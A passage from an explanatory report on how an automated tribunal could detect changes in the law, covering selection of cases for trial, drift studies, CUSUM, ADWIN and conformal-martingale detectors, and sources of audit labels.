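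In other models, one party knows more about the case than the other, and the win rate does not generally tend towards 50%. If landlords know which claims they will lose, they settle those and win most of the rest. Gelbach (2016) shows that a generalised version of the Priest-Klein model can also produce any win rate. So the level of the win rate is weak evidence of what the rule is, although a change in it may still be informative.

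The selection of cases for trial is well documented. In one study of medical malpractice claims that Klerman and Lee describe, experts read the files of both settled and tried cases. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. There is much less evidence on whether selection can completely hide a change. Klerman and Lee know of only one direct test, which used employment discrimination suits. Plaintiffs were expected to bring weaker suits during recessions, when they had less chance of finding other work, and they won a smaller share of trials in those periods. If selection had fully offset the weakness of the suits, the plaintiffs' win rate would have stayed the same. This result supports Klerman and Lee, but the test looked at a change in the strength of cases while the law stayed the same.

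Filing dates can help separate a change in the parties' behaviour from a change in the judges'. Hubbard (2012), in *The Problem of Measuring Legal Change*, used them to study *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision that appeared to make it easier for judges to dismiss a suit based on the complaint alone. In nearly 13,000 published rulings on motions to dismiss, plaintiffs won about half the time both before and after *Twombly*. That could mean nothing had changed, or that selection had hidden the change.

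Hubbard therefore looked at suits filed before *Twombly* but decided after it, whose plaintiffs had chosen to sue under the old standard. If judges had become stricter, defendants should have filed more motions to dismiss, and dismissals should have risen as a share of all suits, even if judges granted the same proportion of motions. Hubbard found no sign of this in data on more than 250,000 federal suits, and concluded that *Twombly* had not changed how district judges decided cases. Gelbach (2012), in *Locking the Doors to Discovery*, also adjusted for the parties' choices, but argued that earlier studies of grant rates had missed part of the decision's effect. Hubbard and Gelbach disagree about *Twombly*, but both reject a simple comparison of win rates before and after a ruling. Such a comparison is even harder for an appellate court that chooses its own cases.

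### Pleading to the new test

Even the parties who do go to court may describe the same dispute differently. On 23 June 2022, in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, the US Supreme Court changed the test for whether a gun law violates the Second Amendment. Courts of appeals had generally asked, among other things, how well the law served a public purpose such as preventing violence. The Court rejected that inquiry. If the amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must now show that the restriction is consistent with the nation's historical tradition of firearm regulation.

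After *Bruen*, lawyers who had argued about crime statistics had to argue about eighteenth- and nineteenth-century statutes. The decision also gave people charged with possessing a gun after a felony conviction a new argument against that ban, which appeals courts had repeatedly upheld. This is mixed drift because the legal test changed along with the text of the filings and the incentive to bring a challenge.

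A monitor that tracked the full text of filings would probably have detected the change after *Bruen* within weeks, but the new vocabulary would not have indicated who would win. A challenge that failed under the old test can also fail under the new one, and appeals courts have disagreed about whether the gun ban for people with felony convictions is constitutional under the new test. A monitor that tracked only structured fields, such as the type of weapon and the defendant's criminal record, could not have detected the new arguments, only a change in the mix of cases.

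### Facts that the judge writes

A judge who writes the facts section of a judgment already knows the result and chooses which facts to include by their legal relevance. Under the old rule on late lists, the judge had to say whether the landlord acted in good faith, because the result could depend on it. After the ruling, the judge might record only the date the list arrived. The text of judgments then changes even if landlords and tenants behave as before.

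A shift test on published judgments could detect this, but only after judges had applied the new rule. Like a check on outcomes, it would depend on human decisions made after the ruling. If the tribunal's model decided all the late-list claims, there would be no new judgments from judges on those claims to test.

A model trained on judgments learns partly from facts that nobody had established when the claim arrived. Ovcharov's Ukrainian study shows how this could inflate the model's accuracy. On pre-war decisions, the word-frequency classifier scored 86.5, while the general-purpose neural models scored 64 to 68. Ovcharov attributes the gap to the classifier using the full text and picking up keywords, including explicit outcome phrases, while the neural models could process only the first 512 tokens (word fragments). If those phrases raised the score, the classifier would do worse on claim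 forms, which do not contain them.

### Ukraine before and during the war

Ovcharov compares decisions from 2008–2013, 2014–2021 and 2022–2026. Ukraine's law, courts and caseload all changed over these years. The country lost courts in occupied territory from 2014 onwards, reformed its judiciary in 2017, and later altered procedural deadlines under martial law. Ovcharov also mentions new crimes, such as collaboration with the enemy, but his data cover only civil and commercial cases, so those crimes cannot directly explain why the models did worse.

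The sampling changed as well. Dismissals make up 22% of the pre-war decisions but a third of the decisions in each later period, where the dataset has 50,000 decisions for each outcome. A model trained on the pre-war decisions will therefore tend to predict too few dismissals in the later periods, even if the law had not changed. Ovcharov attributes the pre-war model's poor results on wartime dismissals to new grounds for dismissal under martial law, but the sampling could account for some of the decline. Because the later samples contain equal numbers of each outcome, the dataset also cannot show whether courts began to grant more claims or fewer.

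The middle period might show when the damage occurred, but the answer depends on the model. These are the scores on wartime decisions:

| Training period | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 46.9 | 41.0 |
| 2014–2021 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 60.3 | 59.1 |

The smaller model performed only slightly better when trained on the middle period than on the pre-war one, so nearly all of its loss seems to date from 2022 onwards. Training the larger model on the middle period removed more than half of its loss. Both models had the same cases, so this kind of comparison cannot reliably date a change in Ukrainian law.

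Training one model on all three periods in order further supports Ovcharov's view that new law mostly adds to old law. Over the three stages, the smaller model's score rose by 16.5 points on wartime decisions and by 6.2 on pre-war decisions. Reversed rules should have lowered the pre-war score, unless something in the text, such as a mention of martial law, revealed the date. So most of the original loss probably came from types of case and ways of writing missing from the pre-war data, and less from reversed rules. This result rests on only two training runs.

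Ovcharov also trained a model first on Swiss decisions and then on pre-war Ukrainian ones. It scored higher in every period than the model trained without Swiss data, but it still lost 21.3 points between pre-war and wartime decisions, compared with 20.3 for the other model. He concludes that the drift is intrinsic to how legal language evolves. But the result would look the same if the war had mainly changed which disputes came to court, because Swiss decisions could not have prepared a model for that either. The study cannot show how much of the loss came from changes in the law, the courts or the caseload.

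### What an input alarm means

An input monitor alerts the tribunal to a change in the incoming claims, possibly long after the rule changed. Suppose tenants hear about the ruling gradually, so that late-list claims rise by 20 a month while other claims stay at 800 a month. If the tribunal compares each month's claims with the old docket, the PSI does not pass 0.2 until the seventeenth month. By then the model has decided about 6,500 late-list claims and got about 5,800 of them wrong.

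A statistical test on the proportion of late lists would probably raise an alarm in the second or third month, after roughly 400 to 650 wrong decisions. But a test that sensitive would also raise an alarm when the proportion moved by three or four percentage points for another reason, such as the end of the academic year.

Reactions to a ruling can also cancel out. If tenants file 160 more late-list claims a month and landlords settle 160 of them, the tribunal still decides 200. A monitor that counts late lists among the decided claims will show no change, although both sides have responded to the new rule.

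A change that has nothing to do with the law may set off the largest alarm. Suppose the tribunal redesigns its online form and replaces "damage inventory" with "itemised list", and tenants copy the new phrase into their statements. A monitor that checks the text of claims may then flag nearly every claim as different from last year's, even though the model is as accurate as before.

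## Detecting a changed rule from decided outcomes

The ruling on late lists changes how often the model is wrong without changing the facts of any claim. To detect this, the tribunal needs some correct decisions to compare with the model's. Suppose judges independently and correctly decide an audit sample of claims, drawn at random regardless of the model's confidence. For each claim, the tribunal records a 1 if the model was wrong and a 0 if it was right. About one entry in ten is a 1 before the ruling, and about one in four afterwards. But a few errors in a row can also happen by chance, so a detector has to wait until chance is an unlikely explanation. The detection delay is the length of that wait, counted in labelled cases.

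### Adding up the errors

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total of errors beyond the usual number. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, write it as

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − p₀ − δ)

where e_t is the 1 or 0 for the latest case, p₀ is the normal error rate and δ is a tolerance. The test raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold λ. Because S cannot fall below zero, a long run of correct decisions before the ruling does not build up a credit that later errors would have to cancel.

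On the deposit docket, p₀ is 0.10. With δ = 0.07 and λ = 8, each error adds 0.83 to the total and each correct prediction subtracts 0.17. Before the ruling, the total loses 0.07 per case on average and keeps returning to zero. After it, the total gains an average of 0.26 − 0.17 = 0.09 per case and takes about 8 / 0.09 = 89 cases to reach the threshold. The delay grows in proportion to λ, but the time between false alarms grows exponentially, so a tribunal can make false alarms rare with a modest increase in delay.

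The values 0.07 and 8 come from comparing two hypotheses about each case. An error is more likely if the error rate is 26% than if it is 10%, and counts ln(0.26/0.10) = 0.956 in favour of a change. A correct prediction counts ln(0.74/0.90) = −0.196. These are the steps of 0.83 and −0.17 multiplied by 1.15. Their average after the change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence a typical case provides:

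KL = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

With p₁ = 0.26, this is 0.26 × 0.956 − 0.74 × 0.196 = 0.104. A standard approximation for the best achievable delay is then

delay = ln(γ) / KL

where γ is the average number of labelled cases between false alarms. For one false alarm per 10,000 cases, ln(γ) is 9.21, and the delay is again about 89.

### A ruling that affects few claims

Suppose the ruling had affected only 20 of the 1,000 monthly claims instead of 200. The model would make 18 errors on them instead of 2, and total error would rise from 10% to 11.6%. The KL divergence is 0.116 × ln(1.16) + 0.884 × ln(0.884/0.90) = 0.00136, so the delay is about 6,800 labelled cases. Detection would take nearly seven months even if judges checked every claim.

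On the affected claims alone, however, the error rate jumps from 10% to 90%. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(9) − 0.1 × ln(9) = 1.76, and a test run only on this fact pattern needs about 5 cases. The tribunal would not know in advance which pattern to test, so it might run 100 tests at once, one for each pattern. To keep the combined rate at one false alarm per 10,000 cases, each test can raise only one per million. That increases ln(γ) to 13.8 and the delay to about 8 cases.

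| What the tribunal watches | Error before | Error after | KL | ln(γ) | Delay in cases watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims, 200 in 1,000 affected | 10% | 26% | 0.104 | 9.21 | 89 |
| All claims, 20 in 1,000 affected | 10% | 11.6% | 0.00136 | 9.21 | 6,800 |
| Affected pattern only | 10% | 90% | 1.76 | 9.21 | 5 |
| Affected pattern, one of 100 watched | 10% | 90% | 1.76 | 13.8 | 8 |

The delays of 5 and 8 count only cases with the affected pattern. If these are 20 in every 1,000, a random audit has to label about 260 claims to find 5 of them and about 390 to find 8, still far fewer than 6,800. The allowance for 100 tests is also cautious, because it is needed only if patterns overlap, so that a single claim can feed many tests. Watching more patterns adds little delay because the delay depends on the logarithm of their number, and even 10,000 patterns would raise it only to about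 10 or 11 cases. Defining the patterns beforehand is the harder problem. If the claim form had no field for the date of the landlord's list, the tribunal could not watch late-list claims separately.

The approximation assumes that cases are independent, that labels are correct and that the tribunal knows both error rates. The tribunal can easily estimate the old rate but has to guess the new one. If a test were designed for a rise to 26% and the rate rose only to 11.6%, its total would fall by an average of 0.054 per case and keep returning to zero. The delay is also an average, so the alarm can come much later.

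The formula is accurate only when γ is very large, and for small changes 10,000 is not large enough. In a finer approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, the threshold h is the solution of (e^h − h − 1) / KL′ = γ, where KL′ is the divergence with p₀ and p₁ swapped, and the delay is (h − 1 + e^(−h)) / KL. This gives delays of about 55 cases instead of 89, and about 1,400 instead of 6,800. The simple formula sets the threshold too high, which makes false alarms much rarer than the tribunal asked for and the delay longer than necessary.

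For the single pattern, the simple formula is a good approximation. A test that raises an alarm once errors have outnumbered correct predictions by four since the last reset takes 4.8 cases on average to detect the change, with one false alarm per 9,220 cases. When only 20 claims are affected, watching the pattern therefore still requires fewer audited claims than watching the whole docket, but by a factor of about five, not 26.

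### Comparing recent cases with older ones

The CUSUM test needs a figure for the normal error rate. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) instead compares recent cases with older ones. It keeps a window of recent errors, tries different ways to split the window into an older and a newer part, and signals drift if the two average error rates differ by more than a bound. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the bound as

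ε = √( (1/2m) × ln(4|W|/d) )

|W| is the number of cases in the window, and d sets how readily the test gives a false alarm. In the original method, m is 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts. When ADWIN finds drift, it drops the older part, so the window grows in quiet periods and shrinks after a change.

If the window holds 1,000 labelled claims from before the ruling and d is 0.002, ε falls below 0.16, the difference between the two error rates, after about 410 new claims. That is several times the CUSUM delay, although the two false-alarm settings are not equivalent. ADWIN takes longer because it does not need to know either error rate, and because this form of the bound is loose. For a rise to only 11.6%, it would need more than 38,000 cases on each side of the split.

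The result of any such comparison depends on where the data are split. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) illustrate this with a quantity whose average rises steadily over 100 time steps. A split near the end shows the latest data accurately but blurs everything before it, while a split near the start shows the earliest data accurately but blurs everything after it. A split in the middle makes the two distributions look closer together than the true start and end points are. They argue that an alarm shows only that two chosen samples differed, and that with real data there is usually no way to check whether a drift occurred.

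A tribunal that compared each month's error rate with the previous month's could miss a gradual reinterpretation. If the rate rose from 10% to 26% by one point a month, each difference would be smaller than the roughly 1.3 points that chance alone typically produces between two months of 1,000 claims. Comparing each month with a fixed reference year would reveal the trend, but it would also pick up every unrelated change since that year. Averaging over a long recent window can hide an abrupt change. If a ruling two weeks ago raised the error rate from 10% to 26%, the average over the past three months would still be under 13%.

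Law has the advantage that rulings are dated, so a tribunal that already suspects a particular decision of changing the rule can split the record on that date instead of searching for the best split point. Researchers studying a closed set of judgments can also use regressions or decision trees, but a live system has to assess each case as it arrives.

### How often the detectors are right

Error-based detectors perform very differently in benchmarks depending on the kind of change. In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers once, left them unchanged and fed them batches of new data. On three artificial datasets with an abrupt change, ADWIN raised its alarm in the right batch every time and never before it. When one class was twice as common as the other, ADWIN still raised no false alarms, but it reacted only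 after most of the remaining batches had passed. This delay matters for courts where one side usually wins. With very slow changes, the error-based detectors often raised an alarm before any drift had begun.

The same study used two real datasets with known changes. ADWIN identified the exact week in which an Australian electricity market changed its trading rules. In the flight-delay data, where the pattern changes at the weekend, it gave false alarms on one or both of the two preceding weekdays, depending on the classifier. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues doubt that detectors of this type are reliable enough for practical use, since nobody can know in advance whether a change will be abrupt or slow.

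Local changes are harder still to detect. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (Aguiar and Cano, 2023) tested nine detectors on 2,760 artificial streams, in which a change could affect part of one class, all of one class, or several classes. The classifier was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from one case at a time. The results for four of the detectors show the range. The Page-Hinkley test is a variant of CUSUM. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) compares the classifier's error rate with its lowest so far, and the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) measures the gaps between errors.

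| Detector | False alarms per stream with no drift | Drifts caught, part of one class | Drifts caught, all of one class | Share of alarms that were correct, all drifting streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 4 | 22% | 39% | 7.4% |
| Page-Hinkley | 12 | 64% | 76% | 5.2% |
| DDM | 3 | 5% | 6% | 1.8% |
| EDDM | 62,914 | 97% | 91% | under 0.01% |

EDDM caught nearly every drift because it raised alarms almost constantly. When ADWIN caught a drift, it took an average of 2,728 cases if the drift affected part of one class and 1,909 if it affected the whole class. The late-list ruling is a local change of this kind, so these figures are a better guide to it than ADWIN's perfect score on the abrupt changes. But they are for detectors that monitor one overall error rate. Aguiar and Cano did not test separate detectors for separate fact patterns, which would probably bring the largest gain, based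 on the arithmetic above.

### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale detects change by testing whether labelled cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent cases from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, but a sequence with cases from before and after an overruling is not. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2003.

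1. Give each labelled case a score for how badly the model predicted it, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the recorded outcome.
2. Compute a p-value, the share of cases so far, including this one, that score at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Let an imaginary gambler start with a capital of 1 and bet that the p-values are not spread evenly. The odds are fair if they are, so the gambler has no way to expect a profit unless exchangeability fails.

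With only two possible outcomes, every wrong prediction gets a higher score than every correct one. Wrong predictions are 10% of the old cases on the docket, so their p-values range from 0 to about 0.1. Suppose the gambler's capital is multiplied by 2.6 when the p-value is at most 0.1 and by 0.822 otherwise. Under exchangeability, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.6 + 0.9 × 0.822 = 1, so the bet is fair. After the ruling, about 26% of cases have p-values that low. The logarithm of the capital then grows by 0.104 per case, the same KL divergence as before, and a gambler who starts on the day of the ruling reaches 10,000 after about 89 cases.

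If the cases are exchangeable, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 10,000 to at most 1 in 10,000, however long the test runs. The tribunal can therefore check the capital after every case without increasing the risk of a false alarm. The method uses only ranks, so it needs no estimate of the normal error rate.

In a long quiet period, the gambler loses nearly everything. On these odds, the capital after 1,000 cases under the old rule would typically be around e^(−81), and recovering it would take hundreds of cases after the ruling. Practical versions therefore restart the bet, as CUSUM does. They give up the lifetime guarantee and instead control the average time between false alarms. New cases also join the comparison set, so errors that were surprising in the first week become ordinary after a few months, and a change that has not been detected by then may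 never be.

### Separating new kinds of case from a new rule

Exchangeability also fails when only the mix of cases changes. Suppose 100 of the docket's 800 other claims concern shared student flats, and the model gets 30% of those wrong. A new campus then adds 200 more such claims a month. The model now makes 160 errors on 1,200 claims, so its error rate has risen from 10% to 13.3% even though the law is the same. A CUSUM test or an ordinary conformal martingale could raise an alarm over this increase.

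Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) built *WATCH* to tell the two situations apart. It uses weighted conformal martingales, which weight each earlier case by the ratio of the new density of its facts to the old one. Shared flats went from 10% to 25% of the docket, so each old shared-flat claim gets a weight of 2.5, and every other old claim gets 0.75/0.90 = 0.833. In 1,000 old claims, the 30 errors on shared flats now count as 75 and the other 70 errors as 58. The total is 133, or 13.3%, which matches the model's error rate after the campus opens. The weighted p-values therefore stay evenly spread, so the gambler does not profit.

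The capital still grows after the ruling on late lists, even with reweighting. Late-list claims are as common as before, so reweighting leaves their expected error at 10%, while the actual rate is 90%. *WATCH* can therefore adapt to mild covariate shift and still raise an alarm for concept drift.

The system has to estimate the weights from unlabelled claims, and bad estimates can cause false alarms or hide a real change in the law. Reweighting also fails for claims unlike anything in the old data, because there are no similar earlier cases to reweight. *WATCH* treats such extreme covariate shift as a second possible reason for an alarm. And the weights account only for recorded facts, so an unrecorded change, such as worse receipts, would set off an alarm even though the law had not changed.

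### Why the error rate is an imperfect proxy

The student flats show that a model's error rate can rise without a change in the rule, and it can also stay level when the rule changes. Suppose judges have discretion over 100 late-list claims, and tenants win 40 of them in no predictable pattern. The model always predicts a landlord win, so it is wrong in 40 cases. A higher court then replaces the discretion with a rule that tenants win whenever the list is more than 14 days late, which is true of 40 of the 100 claims. The old model is still wrong in 40 cases, although a retrained model could now get all 100 right.

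Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, prove when a rise in error justifies retraining. They compare a model's loss, such as its error rate, with the optimal loss, the lowest any model of the same type could reach. If the optimal loss is the same before and after a change, and the training method finds the best model given enough data, then the old model's loss rises exactly when retraining would help. If the optimal loss changes, the old model's loss can rise when retraining would not help, or fail to rise when it would. In the example of the 14-day limit, the optimal loss fell from 40% to zero.

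Legal changes will often break this condition. A fixed limit makes outcomes more predictable, but a vague new test can make them less predictable, as when patent examiners disagreed more after *Alice*. Suppose the higher court had held that late landlords lose only "in serious cases", and tenants then won 40% of late-list claims instead of 10%. The model's errors on the 200 claims would rise from 20 to 80, and total error would reach 16%. An alarm would be correct, because the law has changed. But if the claim form does not show which cases are serious, a landlord win is still the better prediction for each of these claims, so retraining would not reduce the errors.

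The 2022 paper also tested eight types of model on eleven datasets, with 1,000 repetitions. When only the mix of inputs changed, accuracy fell for every combination except two, where the result was unclear. In their 2023 survey, Hinder and colleagues describe the connection between a model's loss and real drift as vague and conclude that loss-based detectors are unsuitable for monitoring drift in general.

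A tribunal can reduce the problem by tracking outcomes as well as errors. Among claims where the list was more than 14 days late, the share won by tenants would jump from 40% to 100% after the fixed limit took effect, whatever the model predicted. This works only if someone has already chosen the right pattern to watch.

### Retraining without a detector

Some researchers question whether a detector is needed. Gower-Winter and colleagues compared models that use drift detectors with random forests, which combine many decision trees, on eleven real or partly real data streams. Two of the forests had no detector and were retrained at fixed intervals, one on all data so far and the other only on recent data. When the more elaborate streaming models received new labels at the same intervals, one of these two forests had the highest accuracy on all eleven streams, by 0.4 to 6.6 percentage points.

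Khan and Sadaoui also found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of detector. They compared 15 methods by the AUC (also called AUROC) of the classifier's predictions. On artificial streams with abrupt changes, an adaptive random forest, which replaces its weaker trees as data arrive, averaged 0.94, while a single Hoeffding tree with ADWIN averaged 0.60. On two real datasets, the forest averaged 0.73 and the tree with ADWIN 0.76, and a different ensemble did best with 0.88. These figures measure how well the models predicted, so they do not show which method detected a change soonest.

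A model retrained on all past decisions adapts slowly to an overruling. Suppose the tribunal has three years of training data from under the old rule on late lists and adds new decisions every month. Tenants won 10% of the old late-list claims and win 90% of the new ones. The model will predict a win for the tenant only once tenants have won more than half of all late-list claims in its data, which takes another three years. If the tribunal trains only on the latest twelve months, it takes six months. Gower-Winter and colleagues found that old data usually helped on their data streams, but old decisions on late lists would make the model's predictions worse until someone removed them.

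### When retraining hides the change

A model that learns quickly from new decisions avoids this delay but can prevent its own detector from raising an alarm. At an error rate of 26%, the CUSUM total on the docket needs about 89 labelled cases to reach the threshold of 8. If the model relearns the rule on late lists after 50 labelled cases, the total has reached only about 4.5. The error rate then returns to normal, and the total falls back to zero without triggering the alarm.

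Minato and colleagues call this the blind spot paradox. They paired detectors with several models on artificial financial data containing 1,080 drifts in all:

| Model | Drifts caught by Page-Hinkley | Drifts caught by ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest | 0 | 1,063 |
| Random forest that does not replace its trees | 913 | 959 |

With a single Hoeffding tree, Page-Hinkley caught 932. It caught none with the adaptive forest because it has to accumulate evidence over many cases, and the forest adapted before it could. ADWIN compares averages within its window, so a short burst of errors was enough for it to detect a change. This advantage depended on how often ADWIN ran its test. In another experiment, the forest checked for changes after every case while the external ADWIN checked only every 32 cases, and ADWIN missed more than half of the largest changes.

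Larger changes can be harder to detect than moderate ones. With a CUSUM threshold of 25, Minato and colleagues detected none of the drifts that raised the error rate by less than 11 percentage points, 92% of those that raised it by about 33, and 4% of those that raised it by 50. The forest adapted so fast to the largest changes that less evidence built up. Existing trees that kept learning accounted for 98.6% of the recovery, and the first replacement of a tree accounted for less than 1%.

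Lowering the threshold does not reliably solve this. On a real stream of insect measurements with one gradual change, the Page-Hinkley test raised 86 alarms with the adaptive forest and 7 with the single tree. The forest caused more alarms because it kept replacing trees unnecessarily, and each new tree made extra errors while it learned. Using a forest that does not adapt restores the evidence of a change, but under the most severe change its accuracy was about 24 points lower than the adaptive forest's after recovery.

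A tribunal could avoid that loss by keeping a frozen copy of the model, which would decide no claims, and running the CUSUM test on the copy's errors on the same audit sample while the current model went on learning. The copy's error rate would stay at 26% after the ruling, so the alarm would come after about 89 labelled cases even if the current model had already recovered. The alarm would still be useful then, because claims decided under overruled law can't be reopened until someone knows about them. If judges audit 50 claims a month, a model that needs 50 labels to relearn the rule will decide about 200 late-list claims under the overruled law before it recovers.

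## Where an automated court gets outcomes to check against

The CUSUM test on a frozen model needs correct decisions to compare with the model's answers. When judges decided every deposit claim, each judgment provided one. Once the model decides the routine claims, most of the tribunal's new records are the model's output. Independent outcomes then come only from appeals, reviewers who override the model, claims the tribunal already sends to judges, and audit samples.

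### The model's own decisions

The model's decision may bind the parties once the appeal deadline has passed, but it can still be wrong under the governing law. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) examines how the labels in a dataset can differ systematically from the outcome people care about. If the labels are the model's own decisions, they match its predictions by construction, so a detector that compares the two finds no errors before or after the ruling on late lists, whatever the higher court held.

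Retraining on these records strengthens the old rule. Suppose the tribunal has three years of decisions by judges, in which tenants won 720 of 7,200 late-list claims. A year of decisions by the model adds 2,400 such claims and no tenant wins, so the tenants' share of wins in the training data falls from 10% to 7.5%. The retrained model gives the landlord a higher probability of winning than before, although tenants should win nine times out of ten.

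Adding a few human decisions to the same records can also mislead. If judges audit 5% of claims at random, they decide about 10 of the 200 late-list claims each month and award 9 to the tenant, while the model awards the other 190 to the landlord. The official record shows tenants winning 4.5% of late-list claims, less than half their share under the old rule. Anyone who charted these results would conclude that the ruling had hurt tenants. The tribunal therefore has to record who decided each claim and calculate the model's error rate only from claims that a human decided independently.

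### Appeals

An appeal court's application of new law is authoritative, so a successful appeal is a good label, but it comes late. Suppose an appeal takes six months. Appeals already under way could reveal the change sooner if the ruling applies to them, but few tenants would have appealed over a late list while the law was settled against them, so most of the informative appeals start after the ruling. By the time the first results of those appeals arrive, the model has decided 1,200 late-list claims and got about 1,080 of them wrong.

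Appeals are also a poor measure of how often the model is wrong. If tenants appeal in 10 of the 180 wrongly decided claims each month and win them all, the tribunal sees reversals in 1% of its decisions, while the true error rate is 26%. Without further assumptions, the tribunal can conclude from those 10 reversals only that the error rate on late-list claims is between 5% and 100%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives a method for narrowing such ranges, but the method depends on assumptions about why some outcomes are observed and others are not.

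The model's mistakes show up in appeals only if the party who loses from them is willing to appeal. A tenant may not think a small deposit is worth the trouble, while a landlord with hundreds of flats has a reason to contest a bad rule. So a change in the law that favoured landlords would probably show up in appeals sooner than one that favoured tenants.

### Overrides

If judges review the model's draft decisions before the tribunal issues them, their corrections are available within days. These corrections are useful even if the judges miss some errors. Suppose they review all 1,000 claims each month and catch one error in five, whatever the type of claim. They would override 20 decisions a month before the ruling and 52 after it. By the formula for detection delay, a CUSUM test on overrides would need about 500 reviewed claims, or half a month, to detect the change.

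But this assumes that reviewers stay equally alert and know about the ruling. If they came to trust the model and caught only 8% of its errors, they would override about 21 decisions after the ruling, almost as many as before. A stable override rate can therefore mean either that the model is still right or that reviewers have stopped looking closely.

### Claims already sent to judges

The tribunal's OOD detector sends a judge disputes such as the one over the houseboat mooring, but no late-list claims. The judge's decisions are independent of the model, but they would not reveal the ruling because none of them involve late-list claims. They would be useful if a court changed the rule on moorings.

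Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues called this kind of gap the selective labels problem in 2017. Their main example was bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also uses. A court wants to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial. If a judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have appeared, so judges' past decisions determine which outcomes the data include.

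*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the recorded label as Y = ZY\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if it is observed and 0 if it is not. Missing outcomes are a bigger problem when Z depends on something that isn't in the data, such as a defendant's manner in the courtroom. This complication doesn't arise when software routes claims by their recorded facts, but it does with appeals, because a tenant may decide to appeal after finding a photograph that was never in the file.

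One approach uses differences between human decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would detain, so the lenient judge's cases show what happens when such defendants are released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that this approach relies on cases where humans disagree. On the deposit docket, one model treats every late-list claim alike, so there is no such variation. The same paper points out that systems that learn when to hand a case to a human do not solve the problem either, because nobody can assess their accuracy on cases without labels.

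### Fifty audited claims a month

A random audit creates the missing variation on purpose. Every claim has the same known chance of a human decision, so the audited claims represent the whole docket. An audit of 5% gives the tribunal 50 labels a month, and the detection delays calculated earlier in labelled cases then become months:

| Change in the law | What the tribunal watches | Labels needed | Months | Wrong decisions on affected claims |
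|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 claims a month affected | Total error | 89 | 1.8 | 320 |
| 20 claims a month affected | Total error | 6,800 | 136 | 2,400 |
| 20 claims a month affected | That fact pattern alone | 260 | 5.2 | 90 |
| 20 claims a month affected | That pattern as one of 100 | 390 | 7.8 | 140 |

On total error, the narrow change would take more than eleven years to detect, or a little over two on Siegmund's finer approximation.

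These delays assume one false alarm per 10,000 labels, or one in nearly 17 years at 50 labels a month. A tribunal could reasonably accept more. With one false alarm every 20 months on average, the delay for the broad change falls from 89 labels to 66 by the simple formula. Auditing more claims also shortens the delay, but by the same formula, finding the narrow change on total error within two months would take 3,400 labels a month, and the docket has only 1,000 claims.

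### Choosing which claims to audit

A random audit draws, on average, only one of the 20 affected claims each month. If the tribunal knew which pattern to suspect, it could audit all 20, detect the change in a week or two, and still have 30 audits left for the rest of the docket.

Without such a lead, targeting audits can slow detection. Suppose the tribunal splits its 50 monthly audits evenly among 100 fact patterns. Each pattern gets one audit every two months, so collecting the eight cases needed to detect the narrow change takes 16 months, twice as long as with random audits. Auditing the claims on which the model is least confident would miss the change, because the model is 90% confident in its answers on late lists.

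A targeted audit can still measure total error if the tribunal knows each claim's chance of selection. Suppose it audits 30 of the 200 late-list claims and 20 of the 800 others, and after the ruling finds 27 errors in the first sample and 2 in the second. The raw error rate of 29 in 50, or 58%, is too high because the audit oversampled late-list claims. Each audited late-list claim represents about 6.7 claims on the docket and each of the others represents 40, so the estimates are 180 and 80 errors. Together they make 260 errors in 1,000 claims, which gives the correct rate of 26%. This works only if every kind of claim has some chance of selection, so part of the audit should always remain random.

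### Labels that arrive late

An auditor may need weeks to decide a claim, but most detectors are designed for labels that arrive immediately. Cerqueira and colleagues point out that true labels in practice often arrive late, cover only some cases, or never arrive. Sethi and Kantardzic cite a 2010 paper by Žliobaitė titled "Change with delayed labeling: when is it detectable?" If a ruling leaves the claims unchanged, the proof on input monitors shows that no test can detect it until the first labels from after the ruling arrive.

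*What Changed?* (2026) found that late labels delayed detection of a change in P(Y|X) by the same number of samples. Its detector found the change after 1,300 samples when labels were immediate, after 2,300 when they were 1,000 samples late, and after 3,300 when they were 2,000 late. The late labels caused no false alarms and did not affect detection of changes in the inputs. If auditors on the deposit docket took two months over each claim, the tribunal would detect the broad change after nearly four months instead of two.

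The model also recovers more slowly. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) reports a simulation of 100,000 cases with two equally common outcomes, in which late labels led to longer periods when a classifier did worse than a coin toss.

By the time a label arrives, the rule behind it may no longer apply. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) compares the label delay with the time a change takes to complete, and treats the delay as safe if it is a quarter of that time and unsafe if it is twice that time. By this measure, any delay is unsafe when the change is instantaneous. If labels had taken six months to arrive, a model would have learned the American labour board's short-lived joint-employer test after the older test had returned.

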